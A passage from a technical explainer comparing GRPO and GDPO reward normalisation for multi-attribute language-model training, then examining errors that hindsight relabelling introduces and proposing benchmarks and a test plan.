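A developer who already scores every attribute can use ordinary reinforcement learning without rewriting any goals. The algorithm combines the scores into a reward and makes high-scoring responses more probable. A response that meets four of five constraints gets partial credit, which removes much of the problem that relabelling is meant to solve. How well this works depends on how the algorithm combines the scores, and the most common method loses a lot of information.

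### Group Relative Policy Optimization

DeepSeek researchers introduced GRPO in 2024. As described earlier, it compares the rewards of a group of responses to the same prompt, often between four and 16. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward of response $j$ and $G$ is the size of the group. Every token of response $j$ gets the advantage $A_j$, and the update uses the same clipping as PPO.

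If four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Subtracting the mean compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so GRPO needs no critic. Dividing by the standard deviation stops prompts with widely spread rewards from dominating the update.

### What adding the scores loses

To reward several attributes, developers usually add the scores and apply GRPO to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, January 2026) shows the effect in the smallest possible case, with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the totals are 0 and 2, even though the better response then has both attributes instead of one.

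Leaving out the division would separate these two cases, but the total would still not show which attributes a response has. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *BalCapRLa* that, for any fixed set of competing responses, GRPO gives a response the same advantage for the same total, whatever mixture of scores makes it up.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a further problem that arises when attributes conflict. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for detail and 0.11 for brevity, and another scores 0.1 and 0.9. Their totals are 1.01 and 1.00. The standard deviation is tiny, so GRPO turns a meaningless gap of 0.01 into advantages of 0.71 and −0.71.

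### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues' method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_k \frac{r_{k,j} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for attribute $k$. A reward that is the same for every response contributes nothing. The algorithm then normalises these sums over the whole training batch, so that they don't grow as a developer adds attributes. Without this last step, some training runs failed to converge.

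When one response has both attributes and the other has neither, each reward contributes 0.71 to the first and −0.71 to the second, so their advantages before the batch step are 1.41 and −1.41. When the responses differ in only one attribute, the advantages are 0.71 and −0.71. In the example with detail and brevity, the contributions cancel and both responses get 0, which is more sensible than treating one as clearly better.

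GDPO recovers less information than this suggests, though. The water notice from the earlier example had five constraints, and none of the six responses met them all:

| Response | Constraints missed | All-constraints reward, GRPO | Fraction-of-constraints reward, GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friendly tone | 0 | 1.12 | 1.83 |
| 2 | Three sentences, "kettle" | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
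| 3 | Under 60 words, three sentences, no exclamation marks | 0 | −1.12 | −1.94 |
| 4 | No exclamation marks | 0 | 1.12 | 1.83 |
| 5 | Under 60 words, three sentences, "kettle" | 0 | −1.12 | −1.83 |
| 6 | "Kettle", friendly tone | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

GDPO only slightly separates response 2 from 6 and response 3 from 5. It doesn't separate response 1 from 4 at all, although one is unfriendly and the other has an exclamation mark. Four of the six responses are friendly and four have no exclamation marks, so the two attributes carry equal weight.

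This is because GDPO still computes a weighted sum. Dividing each reward by $\sigma_k$ gives attribute $k$ a weight of $1/\sigma_k$, which changes from group to group. The same problem occurs in Liu and colleagues' own example, where two responses have one attribute and a third has the other. They claim that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages, but by their formula the contributions cancel exactly.

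### Rare attributes count for more

The weight $1/\sigma_k$ is smallest when half of the group has an attribute, and it grows as the attribute becomes rarer or more common. In a group of eight, a lone success gets an advantage of about 2.6, while each of four successes gets 1.0. (The figures are 2.5 and 0.9 if we divide by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation, as in Liu and colleagues' examples.) The gap between having the attribute and lacking it is about 3.0 in the first case and 2.0 in the second, so a response with only the rarer attribute outranks one with only the more common attribute.

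This helps when the attribute is worth having and the scorer is reliable. If a model rarely uses a required format, the few correct examples should count heavily. Rare failures count heavily too, and a lone failure among eight gets −2.6. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to care for people with dementia, notes that GDPO therefore lets rare but consistent signals such as safety violations influence training.

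Giving rare successes large advantages is harmful when the judge has marked a failure as a success. In the earlier example of a judge with 90% accuracy, half of the "met" verdicts were false for an attribute that only 10% of responses had. GDPO would give those false successes some of the largest advantages in the batch. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, all else being equal, the minimum error in a GRPO update grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. Like GRPO, GDPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but it does so separately for each attribute, so it should have the same weakness.

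Normalisation can exaggerate small differences between graded scores, even when the scores are accurate. Suppose four responses score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 for politeness. After normalisation, the last one has an advantage of 1.5, the same as if it were polite and the others were rude. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) calls this low-variance amplification. A developer could round such scores, or skip an attribute in any group where the differences are too small to matter.

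### Tool calling, maths and code

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. In the first, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters were trained on 4,000 examples to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, scored the call's correctness, and the other, 0 or 1, scored the format. Averaged over five training runs, the smaller model's accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For the larger model, accuracy was 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 82.2% with GDPO and 81.6% with GRPO.

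Correctness could vary by six points and format by only one, so correctness probably dominated many of GRPO's totals. Some of GDPO's lead may therefore come from putting the two rewards on the same scale. The researchers also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. That version learned to call tools almost as well as ordinary GRPO (29.3%), but none of its answers had the correct format.

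The maths experiment rewarded correct answers and solutions of at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME 2024, a difficult competition, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy: untrained → GRPO / GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens: untrained → GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% → 23.1% / 29.4% | 91.5% → 10.8% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% → 50.2% / 53.1% | 85.6% → 2.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% → 54.6% / 56.9% | 71.3% → 2.5% / 0.1% |

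"Untrained" here means before this round of training. The paper highlights gains over GRPO of up to 6.3 and 2.3 percentage points for the first and last of these models, but neither model became more accurate than it was at the start. The benefit of GDPO was that the models lost less accuracy as their solutions got shorter. The competition has only 30 problems, so 2.3 points is less than one problem, although each accuracy figure averages 16 attempts per problem.

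GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, which covered three models on five maths benchmarks. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equal in one. The paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is therefore better supported for length than for accuracy.

For code, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model with two rewards, one based on the share of tests passed and the other on length. A second version added a third reward based on whether the program ran without errors. With two rewards, GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks, with about as many overlong answers. With three, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO's share of overlong answers was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and its share of programs with bugs was up to 2 points lower.

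### When an easy attribute crowds out a hard one

In the maths experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both algorithms, while correctness fell. Correctness later recovered, more so with GDPO. The length reward improved first because writing less is much easier to learn than solving harder problems.

One remedy is to give correctness a larger weight, just as users set preference weights for detail and brevity. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length. The share of overlong answers barely changed at length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

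This is probably partly because many groups contain no correct answer. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 72% of groups of 16 have no correct solution. In those groups, the correctness advantage is 0 for every response, whatever its weight. Length is the only reward that varies, so it determines the update. With GRPO, the weight on length has no effect in these groups either. Short and long answers have totals of 1 and 0 at full weight, or 0.25 and 0 at quarter weight, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages in both cases.

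A conditional reward avoids this by paying for the easy attribute only if the response also has the hard one:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is short and correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A short, correct solution gets a total reward of 2, a long, correct one gets 1, and a wrong one gets 0. When every solution in a group is wrong, the model no longer gets a reward for the shorter ones.

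Making the length reward depend on correctness worked well with GDPO. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it scored before training, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. On all five benchmarks, it was more accurate and gave far fewer overlong answers than before training. GRPO with the same conditional reward reached only 53.3% on AIME, with 29.2% of answers too long. Once the length reward was conditional, lowering its weight also had the expected effect of making overlong answers steadily more common.

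However, making the reward for one attribute conditional on others makes rewards sparse again. The all-constraints reward is the extreme case, because it gives a reward for each attribute only if the response has all the others. A developer therefore has to decide which attributes to reward on their own. For example, brevity is worthless in a wrong solution, but a friendly tone may be worth rewarding even if a notice is one sentence too long.

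The condition can also be reversed. For image captions, Ye and colleagues reward clear and fluent writing only if the caption is close enough in length to a reference caption. This stops the model from writing ever longer captions to mention more details, or very short ones to avoid mistakes.

### Later tests and criticism

Several papers from 2026 support separate normalisation outside the original tasks. Ye and colleagues combined it with rewards for accuracy, coverage and writing quality. Their 3-billion-parameter model improved on benchmarks for all three views of a good caption. A competing model scored higher on usefulness, but its captions were over twice as long and it did worse than the untrained model in head-to-head comparisons. These results include the effects of the new rewards, so they don't isolate GDPO's contribution.

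*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator on two rewards, a human-preference score and a checklist of whether the image matched the prompt. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, while GDPO improved both. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on two rewards and found that normalising each reward separately kept accuracy near its peak. When the algorithm added the rewards before normalising them, accuracy peaked early and then gradually fell, because the reward with the larger variance dominated.

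The least favourable report, *What Broke & Why* (2026), summarises training logs in which four variants of per-reward normalisation all failed to beat a baseline that gave secondary rewards only after a correct answer. The first variant, plain GDPO with five rewards, failed because its four secondary rewards diluted the correctness reward. This is weak evidence against the algorithm, since one of the runs ran out of memory and another crashed or became unstable. But the proposed remedy, making secondary rewards conditional on correctness, also helped Liu and colleagues.

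*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, so conflicting attributes can pull the same update in opposite directions. The water example supports the first part of this criticism. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* adds that in long conversations, GDPO gives the entire exchange one advantage and so doesn't separate helpful turns from harmful ones. A single response has the same problem on a smaller scale, because every sentence gets the same advantage.

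GDPO also does nothing for a group in which every response has the same attributes. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues address this for GRPO with a fraction-of-constraints reward. They mix the usual advantage with a second one that compares each response with a fixed standard:

$$\delta_j = 2\sqrt{C}\,(r_j - 0.5),$$

where $C$ is the number of constraints and $r_j$ the share that the response met. If every response meets four of five, each gets a $\delta$ of 1.34, although its ordinary advantage is 0. If every response meets one, each gets −1.34.

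On 500 prompts with several constraints, this raised the share of Gemma-2-2B responses that met every constraint from 29.0% to 32.6%, but the share for Llama-3.2-3B rose only from 24.8% to 24.9%. The complete method also samples at several temperatures and penalises failures more than it rewards successes, but it was not consistently better than its separate parts. The fixed standard makes a good group more probable and a bad one less probable, but it doesn't indicate which constraint to fix.

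### How this compares with relabelling

Hindsight instruction Replay is the closest relabelling method to compare with, because it uses the same kinds of prompts and scorers:

| | All-constraints reward | GDPO | Hindsight instruction Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Pass or fail for every constraint | Any score for each attribute | Pass or fail for every constraint |
| Extra responses | None | None | Only if fewer than two responses failed |
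| Instructions | Unchanged | Unchanged | Must split into constraints that an algorithm can delete |
| If no response meets every constraint | No signal | A signal from each attribute on which responses differ | Positive rewards for two failures, under shorter instructions |
| If all responses miss the same constraint | No signal | No signal about that constraint, but a signal from any others on which responses differ | Positive rewards for two failures, under shorter instructions |

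GDPO is easier than relabelling to add to an existing training run. It keeps each response with the prompt that produced it, so its importance ratios start at 1. It can also use ordinary reward models that have no pass mark, because subtracting the group's mean removes the unknown constant in a Bradley–Terry score. Relabelling can't use such a score until somebody sets a pass mark.

Partial credit also weakens the main argument for relabelling. In the earlier example, 62% of groups of six had no full success, but the responses in a group will almost always differ on at least one constraint, so GDPO nearly always gets a training signal. If relabelling is better, the advantage must come from what the model learns from the new instructions, not just from having a signal.

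Relabelling provides a training signal that GDPO doesn't. GDPO gives responses 1 and 4 the same advantage, while relabelling contrasts each response's original instruction with one that omits the constraint the response missed. This contrast is available even when every response misses the same constraint, although relabelling can't then give the model an example of a response that meets it.

Conditional rewards conflict with relabelling. A conditional reward gives nothing to a short but wrong solution, while relabelling would replay that solution as a success at being short. For attributes that matter only when the answer is correct, a developer using both methods should keep correctness in every relabelled goal and leave wrong answers out of the replay.

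As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared GDPO with relabelling. The closest evidence is from Zhang and colleagues, whose relabelling method beat the fraction-of-constraints reward by an average of 2.4 to 3.6 points on three models. That reward adds the constraints together before normalising, which is the step GDPO was designed to improve, and the paper appeared a month before GDPO. In one of its tests, accuracy on individual problems rose fairly smoothly with replay, but with the fraction-of-constraints reward it kept fluctuating on some problems even late in training. Normalising each constraint separately, as GDPO does, might also reduce this instability, so relabelling's lead over GDPO could well be smaller than its lead over the fraction-of-constraints reward.

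A fair comparison of GDPO, replay and a combination of the two would use the same model, prompts, scorers and number of responses for each. The combination could give a whole group one new goal, as in the robot method of Xu and colleagues, so that GDPO can normalise each attribute as usual. That method relabels only groups with low rewards, because relabelling successful groups may add redundant or noisy training data. A developer could do the same with text, using GDPO for most prompts and relabelling responses only for prompts where they rarely come close to meeting every constraint.

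## Errors that relabelling introduces, and how to test for them

Relabelling can mislead a model if a response succeeded by luck or if its new label is wrong. Even with accurate labels, a model may practise mostly easy goals or learn faults. Luck is the best understood of these problems, mainly from work on simulated robots.

### Luck and Hindsight Experience Replay

An agent searching an encyclopaedia for the page on tides might click "random article" and land on the page on lighthouses. Relabelling turns this into a success at "find the page on lighthouses". If the next random click leads to the page on beetles, it becomes a success at "find the page on beetles". In the relabelled data, the button always leads to the requested page, although it would almost never lead to a page chosen in advance.

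Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) overestimates the value of an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. The overestimate occurs for every goal when this action is added to any finite environment. In their experiments, the agent learned to choose the action every time.

They also prove that HER is unbiased if the environment is deterministic, meaning that each action in a given state has only one possible result. To update its estimate for a state, an action and a goal, Q-learning needs a fair sample of the possible next states. HER's sample is normally unfair because HER picks the goal after seeing the next state. When only one next state is possible, picking the goal late can't distort the sample. It still changes how often each combination of state, action and goal comes up in training,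 but the correct values have no error on any combination, so they remain correct.

The theorem assumes that the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. It also describes the average update, so it doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find the correct values. But it helps explain why HER does so well on robot simulators, many of which are deterministic.

### The correction in USHER

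Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call the problem survivorship bias. Leaving out some details, such as the time remaining, they show that relabelling changes the apparent probability of the next state $s'$ to

$$P(s' \mid s,a,g) = \frac{P(g \mid s')}{P(g \mid s,a)}\; P(s' \mid s,a),$$

where $P(g \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that HER will later pick $g$ as the substitute goal.

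In one of their examples, a robot can take a short route with a 75% chance of getting stuck. If the goal lies beyond the danger, only the 25% of attempts that get through can reach it. Every attempt relabelled with this goal is therefore one that got through, so the fraction is 4 for getting through and 0 for getting stuck, and the short route looks perfectly safe.

Reweighting the relabelled data can't fix this, because that data contains no failures. USHER therefore also draws some goals at random, regardless of what the robot achieved. If half of the goals come from each source, the robot gets through in 62.5% of the combined data. Weighting the cases where it gets through by 0.4 and the cases where it gets stuck by 2 restores the true rates of 25% and 75%. In practice, a second network output estimates the probabilities used to calculate these weights.

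HER learned to take the dangerous route in one task and to run a red light in another, while USHER avoided both mistakes. When a robot had to throw a ball that the wind blew off course half the time, USHER succeeded in 75% of attempts and HER in 55%. The two did equally well on deterministic robot-arm tasks. On a physical robot with its short route blocked, USHER reached six of ten goals and HER reached four, but there were too few trials to conclude much.

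USHER's correction needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update, and its proof doesn't cover environments with hidden information. Schramm and colleagues got the best results by limiting the weights to a fairly narrow range, which makes training less noisy but leaves some of the bias.

### Where luck enters text

Adding a given token to a text always gives the same longer text, so luck can't create a false demonstration of "under 80 words". Most of the language-model methods described earlier don't use Q-learning, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly, but the argument about fair samples still applies.

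Users, tools and judge models are less predictable. Two customers may react differently to the same reply, a search tool may return different pages for the same query a day later, and a judge model that samples its verdicts may give a different verdict when it rates the same reply again.

Suppose a customer-service model can answer a complaint with a joke, which pleases 30% of customers, or a plain apology, which pleases 60%. The developer tries each on 500 customers and trains the model to imitate the replies that pleased customers. The training data contains 150 jokes and 300 apologies, so the model learns to joke a third of the time. The share of pleased customers rises from 45% in the trial to 50%, but it would reach 60% if the model always apologised.

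More data of the same kind doesn't help, because a third of the successful replies really were jokes. Repeating the process with new customers, as in the rounds described earlier, lowers the share of jokes to 20%, 11%, 6% and then 3%. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares average rewards, so it keeps pushing the model towards the apology.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested a similar case with a choice between gambling and a certain reward of 1. One of the gambles paid 1 half of the time but lost 2.5 on average. They calculated that a model asked for a reward of 1 would take this gamble a third of the time, however much data it had, and would average a reward of −0.17. In the experiment, a Decision Transformer, which imitates past runs labelled with their total reward, averaged −0.02.

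Their remedy, ESPER, groups runs that show similar behaviour and labels each run with its group's average reward. It learns the groups so that they contain as little information as possible about how the environment's random events turned out.

| Task (best possible average = 1) | Labelled with the run's own reward | ESPER |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
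| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) objects that such groups can still contain information about chance, which the model can't reproduce when it acts.

The remedy can be simpler for text. A developer can show one response to several simulated users, or ask a judge for several verdicts, and use the average as the label. A request for "pleases 60% of customers" would then produce only apologies. This follows from the same argument, but none of these papers tests it on a language model. Real customers usually see only one reply each, so a developer using their reactions would have to average over similar replies and would face the grouping problem again.

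### How much imitation can improve

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, is more positive about imitating successes. He proves that if there is only one kind of success and the model learns the successful examples exactly, its success rate can't fall. For a single choice, like the one between joking and apologising, the relative improvement is

$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the success rates}}{\text{average success rate}}\right)^2.$$

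The two replies succeed 30% and 60% of the time, so the average is 45% and the standard deviation is 15 percentage points. The formula gives a relative improvement of one ninth, from 45% to 50%. If the rates were 49.5% and 50.5%, imitation would raise the average from 50% to only 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

The same number also measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. A developer can calculate it by running the starting and trained models on the successful responses already collected, without sampling or judging new ones. If the number is small, the model has improved little, although Russo leaves open how useful this check is in large-scale training.

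The guarantee no longer holds when the developer trains the model to imitate only outcomes above a threshold that differs from the real aim. In Russo's example, 99 options average 0.5 but vary widely, and one reliably scores about 0.9. At a threshold of 0.8, the reliable option passes about 92% of the time and a typical variable one about 30%. At 0.99, the figures are about 1.5% and 6%, so the model would learn to prefer the variable options. Similarly, training only on responses with a perfect user rating could favour divisive answers over ones that nearly everyone likes.

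### False labels

A false label teaches the model the wrong meaning of a word. If the judge mistook apologies for politeness, as in the earlier example, training scores would rise but people's ratings of politeness wouldn't. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce the same gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that relabelling is responsible.

The most direct check is to have people read a sample of the labels. If they find 180 of 200 correct, accuracy is probably between 86% and 94%. The sample should include enough examples of each attribute, because with only 20 labels for politeness, the accuracy estimate for that attribute would be uncertain by about 13 points either way. The check is worth repeating later in training, since the judge's error rate can rise.

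### Drift towards easy goals

Responses meet easy goals more often than hard ones, so relabelling produces more examples of easy goals. In the earlier example of a notice about the water supply, suppose the model never uses the required word "kettle". Every replayed instruction will then omit that requirement, so the model will get positive examples of meeting other requirements but none of using "kettle".

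An average success rate can hide this drift. In the earlier example of five independent constraints, the model met each one 60% of the time and all five in 7.8% of responses. Suppose that after training it meets four of them 80% of the time and the last one 20% of the time. The average has risen to 68%, but the model still meets all five in only 8.2% of responses. To detect drift, a developer has to check both the success rate for each constraint and the share of responses that meet all five.

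This example is hypothetical. In the closest published results, Hindsight instruction Replay raised full success on all seven benchmarks for all three models, so if any drift occurred, it didn't cancel the benefits. There is better evidence of drift in agents, such as the weak results on rare "examine" tasks in Hindsight Supervised Learning.

Mixing data from different goals can cause a related problem. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that relabelled imitation can make a model worse at a goal it had already learned. Suppose response A sounds formal to 90% of raters, while response B sounds formal to 60% and is also short. The model answers 90% of requests for "formal" with A and the rest with B, and it always answers requests for "short" with B. If requests for "short" are nine times as common, B makes up 91% of the data.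 After relabelling and imitation, the model answers requests for "formal" with B about 87% of the time, and the share of those answers that raters call formal falls from 87% to 64%.

This doesn't contradict Russo's proof. The new model is better at sounding formal than the mixture of responses it learned from, but worse than the original model was when asked to be formal.

Eysenbach and colleagues correct the problem by also training a second model to imitate all the data without labels. They divide the labelled model's probabilities by the second model's, then multiply by the original model's probabilities for the same goal. In the formality example, this raises success slightly, to 88%. The correction improved results by a median of only 3% on standard goal-reaching tasks, but by 62% when some goals were much more common than others and 149% when some actions were much more common than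 others. Since the method uses an extra model, a developer working with text might first try limiting how often each goal appears.

They also ask whether every outcome should count as a success at some goal. In their experiment, treating some outcomes as failures hurt when there was little data but helped when there was a lot, so discarding trivial goals may become more worthwhile as a training run collects more data.

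### Faults on request

Conditional imitation trains on bad responses with accurate labels, so the model also learns to produce them. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) describes actions with mediocre results as "optimal" supervision "for a mediocre policy". In Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, the label for a wrong answer is an explicit instruction to generate one.

There is some evidence that language models learn such labels well. Putting a negative critique in the prompt sharply lowered the feedback-conditional policy's maths accuracy. A deliberately bad maths answer is mostly harmless, but the same training on insecure code or dangerous medical advice would also teach the model to produce them.

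A user could also trigger the fault by accident. For example, writing "my last answer was incoherent" might produce the behaviour that the model associates with "incoherent". This is an inference from how the training works, and these papers don't test it.

The developer can test for this by asking the model for each fault directly and comparing the results with those of the original model, which could probably produce some faults already. They can also send ordinary prompts, including some that mention the fault in passing, and count how often it appears. If a fault is dangerous, removing responses that contain it from the training data is safer than labelling them. Hindsight Instruction Replay carries less of this risk because it deletes unmet constraints instead of naming the failure.

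### Changes nobody asked for

Asking a model to change one attribute of a text can change others too. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure this by asking models to rewrite existing texts. They use programs to score reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length, then rescale each score to between 0 and 1.

Let $z_0$ be the scores of the original text, $z^*$ the scores the user wants and $\hat z$ the scores of the result. The total error is the distance between $z^*$ and $\hat z$. Chang and colleagues split it into an error along the requested direction, called miscalibration, and an error at right angles to it, which they call a side effect:

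$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\text{error along the request}}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{side effect} = \frac{\text{error at right angles}}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}.$$

Suppose a text scores 0.4 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants difficulty raised to 0.7 with formality unchanged. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.8 for formality. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.3 = 0.33, because difficulty rose by two thirds of the requested amount. The side effect is 0.4/0.45 = 0.89, because most of the change was in formality.

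The test had 2,048 combinations of text and goal. Among the Llama 3 models, which had up to 70 billion parameters, the lowest median side effect was 0.718. A rewrite with this score changes the text about as much at right angles to the requested change as along it. Larger models were better at making the right amount of change, but side effects remained large. The tests covered models only up to 2025, so newer ones may do better.

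Telling the model not to change anything else was ineffective. Sampling many rewrites and keeping the best one worked, which shows that models can avoid many side effects, but it took a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two attributes, penalising the total error. The trained model did about as well as picking the best of 128 rewrites, but it still caused side effects even though the reward penalised them. Relabelling that ignores unrequested attributes is unlikely to do better, although nobody seems to have measured this.

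A developer can run a similar check by scoring every response on every attribute, including attributes the prompt doesn't mention. Prompts with no length limit are an important case, because replay could make their answers longer for the reason given earlier.

### What current benchmarks measure

Most instruction-following benchmarks report how often a model meets every constraint in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared their best small model with three much larger models in December 2025:

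| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-4B with Hindsight instruction Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 87.8 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 86.3 |
| IFBench | 39.5 | 34.7 | 36.1 | 40.5 |
| CFBench | 73.2 | 75.6 | 72.8 | 73.2 |
| InfoBench | 60.6 | 58.4 | 57.4 | 60.8 |
| ComplexBench | 65.7 | 66.8 | 64.4 | 61.5 |
| MulDimIF | 70.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 80.6 |
| FollowBench | 86.0 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.4 |

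Stronger models have since replaced all three of the larger ones, so the table doesn't show what the best current models can do. The scores suggest that these benchmarks measure a fairly narrow skill. A 4-billion-parameter model matched or beat GPT-4.1 on four of the seven benchmarks, but few people would expect it to write better answers overall. DeepSeek-V3.1, which was also the judge, scored highest in the table on CFBench and ComplexBench, where a preference for its own style could have helped it.

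These benchmarks often ignore the quality of an answer beyond its constraints, and they don't measure side effects. Benchmarks built from real conversations also contain few unusual combinations. Chang and colleagues point out that people often ask for text that is more formal and longer, but rarely for text that is more formal and shorter. Their own test gives both combinations equal weight.

Steerability benchmarks, which test how well a developer or user can direct a model's behaviour, provide some of the missing tests. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) introduces SteerEval, which tests goals at different levels of detail, and finds that control gets worse as goals become more specific. SteerEval tests one goal at a time in a single exchange, so it can't show whether goals conflict. *RealControlBench* (2026) covers instruction following, reasoning, safety and agents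 that act over several turns. It measures both whether the model achieved the target behaviour and how much of its usefulness it kept. None of these benchmarks was designed to detect the errors that relabelling introduces, so developers need to add tests for them.

### A test plan

The developer should report how often the model meets each constraint and how often it meets all of them, grouped by the number of constraints in the prompt. Multiplying the individual success rates gives the rate of full success to expect if the constraints are independent. For example, a model that meets three constraints 90%, 80% and 70% of the time should meet all three about 50% of the time. A much lower figure suggests that the constraints conflict.

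A developer can keep some combinations of attributes out of training and reserve them for testing. With ten attributes there are 45 pairs, so the developer might reserve nine and make sure that each attribute still appears in other pairs. The relabelled goals also need to be filtered for reserved pairs, because replay can easily put a pair such as "polite" and "under 80 words" back into the training data by deleting the other constraints from a longer prompt.

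The final test should use a different judge, ideally one from another developer that has taken no part in training or labelling. This only partly solves the problem because judge models can share mistakes, so constraints that a program can check are especially valuable.

People should rate a sample of responses from the trained model and from a baseline without knowing which model wrote each one. They should judge the requested attributes and whether each response does its main task, such as telling residents when the water will be off. They should also check a sample of the relabelled training pairs for accuracy.

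*Train controls with the same budget.* These should start from the same model and use the same prompts, number of sampled responses and number of judge calls:

| Control | How it differs from the full method | What the full method's lead would show |
|---|---|---|
| No relabelling | Partial credit for each attribute, under the original prompts | Relabelling is worth its added complexity |
| Random replay | Replays randomly chosen failures with accurate labels | The rule for choosing failures helps |
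| Shuffled labels | Swaps the new instructions between responses to the same prompt | Accurate labels matter, beyond extra training on the model's own responses |

If the relabelling method uses extra judge calls to check its new goals, the control without relabelling can use the same number to get second verdicts for its rewards. In the control with shuffled labels, some labels will still be true by chance, especially short ones. The developer should count these, because if most labels remain true, a small gap between this control and the relabelling method doesn't show that label accuracy is unimportant.

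Confirming a small difference between methods takes more than one training run. On IFBench's 294 prompts, a score of 36% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. Comparing two models on the same prompts reduces this error, but it doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Three runs of each method would give a rough idea of that variation, but confirming a gap of one or two points would probably take more runs.
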